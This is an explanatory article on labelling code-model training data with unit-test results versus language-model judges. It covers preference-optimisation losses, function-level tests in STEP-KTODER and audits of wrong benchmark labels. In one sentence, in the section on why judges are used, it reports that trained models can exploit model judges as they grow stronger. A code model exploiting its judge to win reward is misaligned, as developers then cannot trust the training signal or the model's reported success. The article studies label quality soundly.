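# Test results or model judgments as training labels for code models: judge errors and their effect on preference optimisation

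## How code models learn from labels of right and wrong

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives every possible program some probability of appearing in answer to a prompt. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and source code, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to reproduce good answers to sample instructions. In a later stage, the model attempts programming tasks, each attempt is labelled right or wrong, and further training makes programs like the right ones more probable and programs like the wrong ones less probable.

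The labels come mainly from two sources. An *execution label* is a pass or fail from running the program against tests. A *judge label* is a pass or fail from a language model that reads the program without running it. Judge labels are easy to get for almost any program and execution labels often are not, so it matters whether judges can replace tests. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced execution labels with judge labels when training a small model, and the resulting model was weaker. How far their result generalises depends on how often each kind of label is wrong and how wrong labels affect the model.

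Training a code model only on correct programs can also raise the probability it gives to incorrect ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this in *CodeDPO* by fine-tuning Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on correct solutions. The probabilities of correct and incorrect code both rose. This is not very surprising, since a wrong program often differs from a right one by only a few tokens, and training on the right one also raises the probability of similar programs. To separate the two, the training has to include the wrong program and lower its probability.

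### One task, from prompt to label

Suppose the prompt is: "Return the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if there is no such number." Developers sample several programs from the model. Each is a *candidate*. Candidate A reads:

```python
def distinct(nums):
    return sorted(set(nums))

def second_largest(nums):
    values = distinct(nums)
    return values[-2] if len(values) > 1 else None
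```

Candidate B is the same except for one line: its `distinct` returns `sorted(nums)`, which leaves duplicates in the list.

A script produces execution labels by running both candidates on some inputs and comparing the results with stored answers. Both candidates correctly return 7 on `[4, 9, 7]` and None on `[5]`. On `[9, 9, 4]`, candidate A correctly returns 4 but candidate B returns 9, so A passes and B fails.

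To get judge labels, developers prompt another model with the task and the program text. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, ask the simplest kind of question: does the code meet the requirement, yes or no? A good judge will detect that B keeps duplicates. It might also mark A as incorrect, for example because A never checks that its input is a list of numbers, even though the task didn't require that check.

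All of these are *outcome labels*, one for the whole program. A *step label* covers one part of a program, here usually one function. B's outcome label is a fail, but its step labels would be a pass for `second_largest` and a fail for `distinct`, the only faulty function. STEP-KTODER, a method by Nechnech and colleagues, trains on both kinds of label.

### The log-ratio

Before this stage of training begins, developers set aside a frozen copy of the model. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for a program. The probability of $y$ under the model in training is $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, and its probability under the frozen copy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. The *log-ratio* is the logarithm of the quotient of the two, the first divided by the second, which is the same as the difference between their logarithms:

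$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

At the start the two models are identical, so every log-ratio is zero. If training brings candidate A to a log-ratio of 2, the model has become $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to write A as it was before. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Adding only the terms for the tokens of `distinct` gives a log-ratio for that one function, to which a step label can apply.

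*Preference optimisation* trains a model to make preferred outputs more likely and dispreferred ones less likely, relative to the frozen copy. Two versions matter here, which differ in whether the labelled programs come in pairs.

### DPO: learning from pairs

Older methods first fitted a separate reward model to human preferences and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the frozen copy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do this in a single step, now known as DPO. Their starting point is that the best possible model under the penalised objective has a known form:

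$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for $R$ gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is a sum over all possible outputs and is too expensive to estimate. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, the chance that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and in the difference the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) written entirely in log-ratios:

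$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The preferred program in each pair is $y_w$ (for "win") and the other is $y_l$ (for "lose"). $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the training data, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. With execution labels, $y_w$ is candidate A and $y_l$ is candidate B.

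Each update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\beta r_l - \beta r_w)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios of A and B. The weight starts at $\beta/2$, shrinks as $r_w$ rises above $r_l$, and grows towards $\beta$ if $r_w$ falls below $r_l$. According to Rafailov and colleagues, a simpler version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

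The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall just as far when A drops a little and B drops a lot as when A rises.

### KTO: learning from single outputs

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, does away with the pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each training example is one program with one mark, desirable or undesirable. The loss is

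$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The value $v$ rises when a desirable program's log-ratio rises above the reference point $z_0$, or when an undesirable program's log-ratio falls below it. $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights for desirable and undesirable programs, and $\lambda_y$ is the weight that applies to the given program. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off.

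The reference point, $z_0$, is the average log-ratio over the model's own outputs, known as the KL divergence. Sampling fresh outputs to compute it would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a small batch with the output that belongs to another prompt, average those log-ratios, and replace any negative result with zero. Their intuition for including $z_0$ is that a model makes no progress by making outputs more probable indiscriminately, because that raises $z_0$ too, so it has to learn what in particular makes the good program good.

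The losses below are for the two candidates, with $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights at 1. The later stage assumes that A's log-ratio has reached +2, B's has fallen to −3, and $z_0$ has moved from 0 to 0.5.

| Loss | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, the pair (A, B) | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| KTO, candidate A | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| KTO, candidate B | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Both methods push A up and B down, but they differ in how strongly they push, which matters when some labels are false. KTO pushes hardest when a program's log-ratio is near the reference point and hardly at all when it is far away on either side. DPO pushes hardest on the pairs that the model orders most wrongly.

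KTO can also use more of the same data than DPO. Suppose a model writes 20 candidates for a task, of which 14 pass and 6 fail. If no program appears in more than one pair, DPO gets 6 pairs and leaves 8 passing programs unused. KTO can use all 20, and its weights make up for the imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting them so that $\lambda_D$ times the number of desirable examples is between 1 and 1.5 times $\lambda_U$ times the number of undesirable ones. In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, but the size of the advantage varied a lot by subject. When they trained one model on general chat feedback, using KTO instead of DPO raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0 to 53.5, but its score on the programming benchmark HumanEval only from 30.1 to 30.9. They call KTO the natural choice for feedback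 that is already binary, as pass and fail labels are, and expect DPO to do better on paired preferences with little noise.

### Two ways for a label to be wrong

If the written requirement is the standard, a pass or fail label can go wrong in two ways.

| | Label: pass | Label: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | right label | false rejection |
| **Program is faulty** | false acceptance | right label |

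Failing candidate A would be a false rejection, and passing candidate B would be a false acceptance. Both tests and judges can produce these errors. Without `[9, 9, 4]`, or another list in which the largest number repeats, candidate B would have passed the tests above.

The false-rejection rate is the share of correct programs that are labelled as failing, which is easy to confuse with the share of fail labels that are wrong. For example, a judge might label 20 programs, 12 of them correct, and fail 3 of the correct ones and 7 of the 8 faulty ones. Its false-rejection rate is 3 in 12, or 25%, while 3 of its 10 fail labels, or 30%, are wrong. The second figure changes with the proportion of programs that are correct, even if the judge stays the same.

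Papers use conflicting names for the two errors. Jin and Chen count correct code as the positive class, so they call a false rejection a "false negative". *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses the same term for a correct solution that fails its tests. The names swap when the positive event is the judge flagging an error. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which studies judges of answers drawn from retrieved documents rather than judges of code, uses "false positive" for an answer that avoids a planted false claim but is flagged anyway. The paper's review of 25 such cases found no genuine false alarms, and in 22 of them the judge had caught a different, real error. Comparing error rates across papers therefore requires checking which event each paper counts as positive and what it takes as the truth.

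### Why use a judge

Running a program checks it more directly than reading it does, but good tests are often unavailable. *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that reliance on high-quality unit tests limits how much code data developers can use for reinforcement learning, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes comprehensive test suites for real-world repositories as hard to obtain.

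Even when tests exist, running the program can be difficult. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, note that a program may need a GPU or exact software versions that nobody can infer from its text, that it may be a fragment that does not run on its own, and that execution takes time. The time adds up when training an agent, a model that edits files and runs commands over many steps. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes test execution as an important bottleneck in such training.

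Human reviewers are the other alternative, but they take a lot of time. Liu and colleagues had 18 developers compare pairs of programs, with three developers assigned to each pair. This took 23.4 person-minutes per task and still left between 15.1% and 40.3% of tasks unsolved.

Finally, tests cannot establish some qualities, such as whether code is readable or a web page looks right. According to the Qwen Team, tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to cheat, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges also take few resources and are faithful to the user's intent, the team says, but they are open to exploitation as the trained model grows stronger. Calling judges faithful seems fair for layout or style, but for correctness it is hard to reconcile with Jin and Chen's finding that language models frequently reject correct code.

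### Early examples and current practice

Researchers first used judge labels to train code models largely on those untestable qualities. For *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues collected 10,000 programming instructions and four responses to each from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated every response from 1 to 5 and gave its reasons. It judged the responses to each instruction on one of five criteria: instruction following, explanation, efficiency, readability or style. The researchers then paired high-rated with low-rated responses to train CodeLlama-7B-Instruct with DPO. The trained model beat larger models on these criteria, and its pass rate on HumanEval also rose, although correctness was not one of the five. The gains on these criteria were smaller when GPT-4-Turbo did the scoring instead, which suggests that part of the improvement was specific to GPT-3.5-Turbo's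 judgments.

*PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) took its labels from tests. The instructions came without tests, so GPT-4 wrote tests and a reference solution (a program taken as correct) for each task. The researchers discarded every set of tests that its reference solution failed, which left 64% of the sets for one source of instructions and 42% for another. The model being trained then wrote at least 20 candidate programs per task. The researchers removed code that would not run, then labelled candidates that passed every test as preferred and those that failed any test as dispreferred. They dropped tasks with no passing candidate. Among the models trained, Magicoder-S-DS improved its average pass rate on four benchmarks from 71.9% to 73.4% with DPO and 76.0% with KTO. CodeQwen-1.5-Chat improved from 76.8% to 79.6% and 79.3% respectively.

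Many current systems use reinforcement learning instead of DPO or KTO. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to one prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 candidates pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, each passing program gets a training weight of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. A false label therefore also changes the weights of the other answers in the group, because it shifts the mean.

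Tests remain the usual source of reward where they exist. *CodeMidas* (2026) runs GRPO on rewards from automatically written tests, with no reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use GRPO, and add a generative reward model, which acts as a judge, in a stage meant partly for coding problems that no program can check. For their fine-tuning data, they kept only solutions that passed the tests. Where prompts had no tests, they generally kept the longer reasoning traces rather than using a judge, assuming that length reflects more thorough analysis. The Qwen Team use tests for repository tasks and a judge with a scoring rubric for web front ends. The fuller version of that judge operates the page in a live browser, so its verdicts are not strictly judge labels.

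Some developers have dropped tests from the reward altogether. *CodeScaler* (2026) presents a reward model for code that needs no test cases and reports that training with it consistently gave better results than training on execution-based rewards. Nechnech and colleagues found the opposite, but the comparison is loose because they used an off-the-shelf language model to label single functions, while CodeScaler is a purpose-built reward model.

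## How running unit tests labels each function

The tests that come with a programming task normally check the whole program, so running them gives an outcome label but no step labels. To get step labels by execution, Nechnech and colleagues built a pipeline that writes separate tests for each function. They later replaced these step labels with judge labels.

Training on step labels comes from mathematics. In *Step-KTO* (2025), a process reward model (a model trained to score intermediate steps) marks each step of a written solution as right or wrong, and a KTO-style loss uses those marks. A function is a convenient step for code because, unlike a line of mathematical prose, it can run on its own with chosen inputs. *DreamPRM-Code* (2025) and *FunPRM* (2026) also treat functions as steps, but use them for a process reward model, whereas STEP-KTODER trains the code model directly on the labels.

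### Splitting the reference solution

The tasks come from the training sets of APPS and TACO, two public collections of programming problems with tests and solutions. For each task, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a code model, rewrites the reference solution as several functions. The researchers instruct it to preserve the program's behaviour, keep the main function's name and arguments, and avoid trivial helper functions. They run the rewritten program on the task's original tests and discard it if it fails. This leaves 5,018 programs with 14,125 functions, an average of about 2.8 per program.

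Candidate A, the correct solution to the second-largest-number task, already has the required form, with `distinct` and `second_largest` as its two functions.

### Writing tests for each function

The same 32-billion-parameter model then proposes four to six test inputs per function. The researchers ask it for a mix of typical and edge cases, such as an empty list or a negative number. To make the tests run quickly, they also ask for small inputs: lists of fewer than five items and integers between −50 and 50.

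A script, not the model, produces the expected outputs by running the reference function on each input and storing the result. The reference function is therefore the *test oracle*, the source of the correct output for each input. For `distinct`, the inputs `[4, 9, 7]`, `[9, 9, 4]` and `[]` would give the expected outputs `[4, 7, 9]`, `[4, 9]` and `[]`.

The researchers keep a test only if the reference passes it, it calls the function, and its result depends on what the function returns. The expected outputs came from the reference, so the first condition removes tests that crash or don't run, but it can't expose a wrong expected output, which is one of the ways test labels go wrong. Because the inputs are small, a function that is correct but far too slow will usually pass.

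Functions with no usable test get a *null label*. The step part of the training loss leaves them out, which is called masking, but their tokens still count towards the outcome part.

### Sampling and labelling candidates

To produce candidates that fit the tests, the researchers strip the reference down to a skeleton. They replace the body of every function with `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing, and keep the names, arguments, descriptions and imports:

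```python
def distinct(nums):
    """Return the distinct numbers in a list."""
    pass

def second_largest(nums):
    """Return the second-largest distinct number, or None."""
    pass
```

The model being trained fills in each skeleton eight times. It may not rename, remove or add functions. Using the model's own attempts keeps the training programs close to what it tends to write.

Running the dataset's tests for the whole task on each candidate then gives its outcome label. For the step labels, a script replaces one function at a time in the reference program with the candidate's version and runs that function's tests.

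Candidate B shows that a function's label can depend on the surrounding program. Its `distinct` returns `[4, 9, 9]` for the input `[9, 9, 4]`, so it fails. Its `second_largest` has no error, and when it runs with the reference version of `distinct`, it correctly returns 4 and passes. If it ran with B's own `distinct`, it would return 9 and be labelled as failing because of the error in `distinct`. Nechnech and colleagues compared the two ways of testing on 43,458 functions and got the same label for 89.4% of them.

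The training set included at most one passing and one failing candidate per task. Among passing candidates, the researchers preferred one whose labelled functions all passed. Among failing candidates, they preferred one with both passing and failing functions, because it shows where the fault is. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, the model in the later judge experiment, this selection gave 6,422 candidates. The researchers added the 5,018 rewritten reference solutions as further examples of correct code.

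Step labels and outcome labels sometimes conflict. In an APPS problem called Task Scheduler, one candidate passed every test in the dataset, but its function for the minimum number of intervals was wrong. The function left a term out of a maximum, so it returned too low a value for some inputs. Its own tests caught the error. The training data for the 3-billion-parameter model includes 1,397 such conflicts. Nechnech and colleagues keep them because without them, most of the benefit of step labels disappeared on the hardest benchmarks.

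Such a conflict can also be a false rejection by execution, where a correct function fails its test. Suppose a candidate's `distinct` returns the right numbers unsorted, and its `second_largest` sorts them. The program is correct and `distinct` does what its description requires, but `distinct` fails its test because the reference happens to return a sorted list.

### The combined objective

STEP-KTODER adds a step loss to the ordinary KTO loss. Each labelled function gets a value $v_i$ from the same formula as in KTO, with the log-ratio of that function alone in place of the log-ratio of the whole program and with a separate reference point for steps. The two losses are then combined:

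$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} (\lambda_i - v_i)\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + \lambda_{\text{step}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of functions with a usable label, $\lambda_i$ is the weight for desirable or undesirable functions, and $n$ is the total number of functions in the program, including those with null labels. A program with many untested functions therefore gets a weaker step signal. In the main experiments, $\beta$ is 0.1 and every weight, including $\lambda_{\text{step}}$, is 1.

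The step loss applies only to programs with at least two labelled functions, which make up about 83% of the training programs for the 3-billion-parameter model. In a program with a single function, the step log-ratio equals the outcome log-ratio, so the step loss repeats the outcome loss when the two labels agree.

### A failing program with one faulty function

Nechnech and colleagues illustrate the method with a candidate that has four functions and differs from the reference in a single line of the last one. The first three functions pass their tests, but the fourth fails, and so does the whole program. They say ordinary KTO penalises all four functions, while STEP-KTODER preserves the three correct ones and penalises only the fourth.

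At the start of training, all log-ratios and reference points are zero, where the logistic function has a slope of 1/4. The outcome loss therefore pushes down the probability of every token in the program with a strength of $\beta/4 = 0.025$. The step loss divides this strength by the number of functions, four here, to give 0.00625, and pushes up or down depending on the function's label.

| Tokens in | Outcome loss | Step loss | Total |
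|---|---|---|---|
| the three correct functions | −0.025 | +0.00625 | −0.01875 |
| the faulty function | −0.025 | −0.00625 | −0.03125 |

So only the step loss avoids pushing down the correct functions. The combined objective still pushes them down at first, but less strongly than it does the faulty one. With four functions, $\lambda_{\text{step}}$ would have to be 4 to cancel the outcome push. The researchers tried values up to 2 and settled on 1 because 2 lowered some scores.

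The benefit of step labels is clearer when the training data also includes the reference solution, as it did for the Qwen models. The reference solution's first three functions are identical to the failing program's. Under ordinary KTO, the reference solution pushes their tokens up by 0.025 and the failing program pushes them down by 0.025, so the model learns nothing about them. With step labels, the reference solution pushes them up by 0.03125 and the failing program pushes them down by only 0.01875. The net upward push of 0.0125 comes entirely from the labels on correct functions.

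### Checks on the labels

Of the 14,064 functions judged testable, 83.2% kept at least one valid test, with an average of about 5.5 tests each. That is reasonable for a short function, but some have far fewer. In a TACO problem called Pair of Shoes, the program has to compare the sizes of left and right shoes. One candidate function instead checked whether all the sizes were different. Its only surviving test used an empty input, so the function passed, which was a false acceptance. The outcome label was still a fail, which is one reason to keep the outcome loss.

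To see how often tests might accept a faulty function, Nechnech and colleagues ran a mutation audit. They made small changes to the reference code of all 11,705 functions that had tests, such as turning a "less than" into a "greater than", swapping "and" for "or", or altering a constant. Of the 27,958 altered functions, known as mutants, 92.6% failed at least one test. The true detection rate may be a little higher, because some mutants may behave exactly like the original, and no test could fail those. But a model's own mistakes can be subtler than a flipped comparison. The audit also can't measure how often tests reject a correct function because it differs harmlessly from the reference.

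In a second check, the researchers examined whether the labels point to the real fault. They took failing candidates that had both passing and failing functions, replaced some functions with the reference versions, and reran the dataset's tests.

| Functions replaced | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| those labelled faulty | 74.9% |
| the same number, chosen at random | 32.9% |
| the same number, labelled correct | 1.2% |

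The random figure is high because programs with step labels have only about 2.7 labelled functions on average, so a random choice will often include the faulty one. The most impressive of the three results is that replacing functions labelled correct repaired only 1.2% of programs. Among programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, replacing the functions labelled faulty repaired 78.6%. In the programs that stayed broken, the remaining fault could be in a function without tests, in a function that wrongly passed its tests, or in how the functions fit together.

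This is good evidence that the labels locate faults in failing programs. It doesn't show whether functions labelled faulty in passing programs are actually faulty, because those programs have no failure to repair. These conflicts seem to matter most for training, but the labels have the least direct support in these cases.

### Cost and the problems left out

Building the data for the 3-billion-parameter model took about 78 GPU-hours: 24 to split the reference solutions, 43 to write the tests and 11 to sample the candidates. The work ran on two graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each, so a small university group could do the same. The split solutions and tests can be reused for other models, so only the sampling and labelling have to be repeated.

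The bigger cost is in the problems that drop out along the way.

| Problems remaining | TACO | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 25,443 | 2,803 |
| With a named main function | 5,832 | 2,767 |
| With a split solution that passes the original tests | 2,559 | 2,459 |

The requirement for a named main function removed every TACO problem rated hard or very hard. Splitting then kept 52% of the remaining easy problems but only 19% of those rated medium. According to Nechnech and colleagues, a program that relies on complex global state (data that all of its parts share) is difficult to split without changing its behaviour. Of the 5,018 problems left, 84% have the lowest difficulty rating in their collection.

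The execution labels in the judge experiment come from short functions with clear inputs and outputs, written for mostly easy problems. Good tests are relatively easy to write for such functions, so the quality of these labels doesn't indicate how good an automatic pipeline's labels would be on a large repository.

### Labels without a trusted solution

STEP-KTODER needs a reference solution for every task. Without one, developers can still run code, but they must get the expected outputs elsewhere.

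In the CodeDPO method, Zhang and colleagues have one model write both the programs and the tests, 15 of each per task, and let them rate each other. Every program and every test starts with a score of 1. In each round, a program's new score is

$$(1-d) \times \text{old score} + d \times \text{sum of the scores of the tests it passes}$$

and a test's new score follows the same rule, using the programs that pass it. The constant $d$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each round counts. The rule is modelled on PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by the rank of the pages that link to them.

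Suppose there are three candidates for the second-largest-number task, two correct ones and candidate B. One test correctly expects 7 for `[4, 9, 7]`, another correctly expects 4 for `[9, 9, 4]`, and a third wrongly expects 9 for `[9, 9, 4]`. Every candidate passes two of the three tests, so counting passes doesn't distinguish them. With $d = 0.5$, every candidate scores 1.5 after one round, but the tests score 2, 1.5 and 1, with the wrong test lowest because the fewest candidates pass it. After the second round, the correct candidates score 2.5 and B scores 2.25. The method relies on correct answers being more common than mistakes, so if two of the three candidates had shared B's fault, B would have scored higher than the correct candidate.

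Zhang and colleagues checked the ranking on HumanEval, which has trusted tests. The rank correlation between their scores and the real accuracy of the programs was 0.86, against 0.77 for counting passed tests and 0.61 for requiring a program to pass every generated test. The order was the same when they trained DeepSeekCoder-1.3B on pairs from each method:

| Pairs chosen by | HumanEval pass rate |
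|---|---|
| (no training) | 31.5% |
| random choice | 21.3% |
| passing all generated tests | 34.8% |
| number of tests passed | 37.2% |
| mutual ranking | 42.1% |

Training on random pairs, whose labels are uninformative, made the model much worse than no training. Building the dataset cost about $80, but it only ranks whole programs and doesn't label individual functions.

Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, set each test's expected output by vote. A model writes the test inputs, a set of sampled programs runs on each input, and the most common output becomes the expected one. Like Nechnech and colleagues, they don't ask the model to predict outputs, arguing that this takes strong reasoning. The sampled programs can come from a stronger model, here GPT-4o, or from the model being trained.

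Many of the resulting tests were wrong. When Jiao and colleagues ran known correct solutions from APPS on them, 82.4% of the tests based on GPT-4o's programs agreed with the solution, but only 62.7% of those based on the smaller model's own programs did. Each problem had about ten tests, so if errors were independent, a correct program would pass all the tests based on the smaller model's programs only about 1% of the time. In practice errors probably cluster in the harder problems, but requiring programs to pass every test would still reject a lot of correct code. The researchers therefore prefer one program to another if it passes a large enough share of the tests and clearly more than the other.

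With this rule, training with tests from the model's own votes worked slightly better than training with the dataset's tests. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 15.4% on APPS before this training, 16.9% after training with the dataset's tests, and 17.4% after training with the voted ones. Jiao and colleagues credit the number of tests, since the dataset has only about five per problem. When they limited the generated tests to no more than the dataset had, the score fell to 14.8%, lower than before training. The half-point lead is too small to show that voted tests are better, but it suggests that execution labels can still be useful when many tests are wrong, if there are enough tests and no single one decides the label.

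### Labelling lines, blocks and thoughts

Execution can also label parts of a program that don't run on their own. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) does this for single lines. The model gets a program up to some line and tries several times to complete it, and the results of those attempts decide the label for that beginning. The method uses binary search to find where an error enters. It tests the program up to the middle line, then moves to the earlier or later half depending on the result. This saves a lot of sampling, but the label partly reflects the skill of the completing model, because a weak model may fail to finish a good start.

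Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, start with a correct program and change one line or block at a time. A teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, either mutates the segment to change what it does or refactors it to do the same thing in another way. They then test the changed segment together with the rest of the original program. If all tests pass, the segment becomes a preferred example, and if any test fails, a dispreferred one. The label depends on the test results even when they differ from what the teacher intended, so a refactoring that accidentally makes a test fail is labelled dispreferred.

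As in STEP-KTODER, everything around the tested part is known to work, so a failure must involve that part. The difference is that the mistakes come from the teacher rather than the model in training, although Ye and colleagues report that the errors in their dataset overlap considerably with that model's own. Their results also favour larger steps. On APPS+, a cleaned-up version of APPS, DPO training with labelled blocks gave a pass rate of 38.8%, against 36.7% with labelled lines. They suggest that many single lines have little effect on whether a program works, and that such lines interfere with training. This is consistent with using whole functions as steps, though they didn't test functions.

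Finally, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CodePRM*, label each step, or "thought", in the plan that a model writes before its code. A thought can't be run, so they sample several programs that follow from it and label it with the programs' average pass rate. If six programs pass 96%, 86%, 100%, 52%, 0% and 10% of the tests, the label is 0.57. A right-or-wrong label would lose information, because a sensible thought can lead to several programs that each fail on one rare case.

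The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of up to 16 attempts at a problem. The model also receives the program and the results of running it, including error messages. A conventionally trained reward model without those results did no better than random choice. The conventional model was also trained on right-or-wrong labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the execution results. But Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and an untrained Qwen model as scorers, and both chose better programs when given the code and its execution results. The process reward model did better than either.

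## Where test labels are wrong

An execution label records whether a program gave the expected outputs for a set of inputs on one machine. It is reliable only if the inputs expose the program's faults, the expected outputs are correct, the tests check nothing beyond the written requirement, the tests actually run, and the machine doesn't affect the result. Each condition has failed in datasets that researchers use to train code models or evaluate judges.

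Wrong test labels also distort measurements of judges, because researchers usually score a judge against execution labels. If a correct program is labelled as failing, a judge that rightly passes it is marked wrong.

### Tests too weak to expose a fault

Nechnech and colleagues describe a shoe-pairing function that passed when tested only on an empty input. It checks whether all the sizes are different, when it should check whether left and right shoes match. Both checks return True when there are no shoes. But for a single matching pair, one left and one right shoe of size 21, the function returns False instead of True. The high average detection rate in the mutation audit doesn't rule out individual functions like this, with almost no useful tests.

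In the task-scheduler problem, the weak tests were the dataset's own. The problem asks for the length of the shortest schedule when identical tasks need a gap between them. The usual solution computes a lower bound from the most frequent tasks and returns the larger of that bound and the number of tasks. The candidate returned only the bound. With two each of tasks A, B and C and a gap of one interval, the bound is 5, but six tasks need six intervals. The dataset evidently has no test like this, because the whole program passed.

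The dataset's tests caught the shoe fault and missed the scheduler fault, while the function tests did the opposite. Training on both kinds of label therefore gives some protection when one set of tests is weak.

Well-known benchmarks have the same problem. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, audited the programs that Jin and Chen had used to study judges. Each task pairs the benchmark's canonical solution with a faulty program. Of the faulty programs, 12 of the 164 from HumanEval and 35 of the 40 from QuixBugs, a set of short algorithms, passed the collection's tests. The hidden check is empty for 34 of the QuixBugs tasks, which probably explains most of the QuixBugs passes.

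### Tests that never run

The same collection includes 533 pairs from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems. Their tests have the following form, shown here for the second-largest-number task:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([4, 9, 7]) == 7
    assert candidate([9, 9, 4]) == 4
    assert candidate([5]) is None
```

These lines define `check`, but nothing in the released files calls it, so its assertions never run. Any program that loads without an error therefore passes, including candidate B.

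Farrag reran the programs with and without the missing call:

| MBPP programs that pass | Assertions never called | Assertions called |
|---|---|---|
| canonical (533) | 533 | 507 |
| faulty (533) | 252 | 0 |

The other faulty programs had failed only because they would not load. This error is easy to catch by running one program known to be wrong. Nechnech and colleagues' pipeline guards against it by discarding tests that never call the function.

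### Faulty reference solutions

Farrag describes an MBPP task in which the program must return the smallest natural number *n* such that *n*! is a multiple of the input. The task's example gives 4 for an input of 5, but 4! is 24, which 5 does not divide. The canonical program makes similar mistakes. For an input of 7 it returns 6, but 6! is 720, which 7 does not divide. Tests based on this program that use 5 or 7 as an input would reject every correct candidate and accept candidates that make the same mistakes.

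The function tests in STEP-KTODER can't reveal a faulty reference, so the only independent check is that the rewritten reference must pass the dataset's original tests. A faulty reference that passes those tests also enters the training data for the Qwen models as an example of correct code.

Farrag checked the canonical solutions against HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more test inputs to the original benchmarks. Where MBPP+ had no usable tests for a task, Farrag ran the released assertions instead. 17 HumanEval and 8 MBPP canonical solutions failed. The 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 distinct tasks, so each canonical solution appears in about six pairs on average, and the 8 that failed appear 46 times. A judge that correctly rejects one of them can therefore be marked wrong several times.

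The stronger tests were not always right either. Farrag checked the disputed programs against their written requirements. Labels produced this way are called *adjudicated labels*. Among the canonical programs the audit set aside, 18 were defective, 8 had an ambiguous requirement, and 3 had a test with the wrong expected output. In at least one other case, the MBPP+ reference had the same defect as the canonical program, so both gave the same wrong answer.

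After the audit, 424 programs still counted as correct, including 164 Java translations of HumanEval solutions. Farrag later found that 79 of the 424, nearly a fifth, fail on inputs the requirements allow.

Of these defects, 36 came to light when Farrag replayed test inputs that a model had written for another part of the study. Another 39 came from a systematic check of every program that at least one judge had rejected when asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. Besides the programs already known to be defective, 97 fell into this group:

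| Result of checking the rejected program | Programs |
|---|---|
| defect confirmed | 39 |
| requirement ambiguous | 29 |
| no defect found | 23 |
| earlier classification kept | 6 |

In 29 of the 39 confirmed cases, a judge that rejected the program had named the actual defect, so a correct review was scored as a false rejection. However, 28 of the 39 are Java translations, many with faults specific to the language, such as integer overflow. In 22 cases the program fails only at a numeric limit, which a reasonable reader of the requirement might not count as a fault.

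The search also concentrated on programs that judges had rejected, which favours the judges. Programs that every judge accepted got much less scrutiny, so some with defects that all the judges missed could still be labelled correct. Nearly all the corrections changed a judge's apparent error into a correct judgment, and they considerably lower the measured false-rejection rates. Farrag therefore uses the audited labels for the main results and the adjudicated labels to check them.

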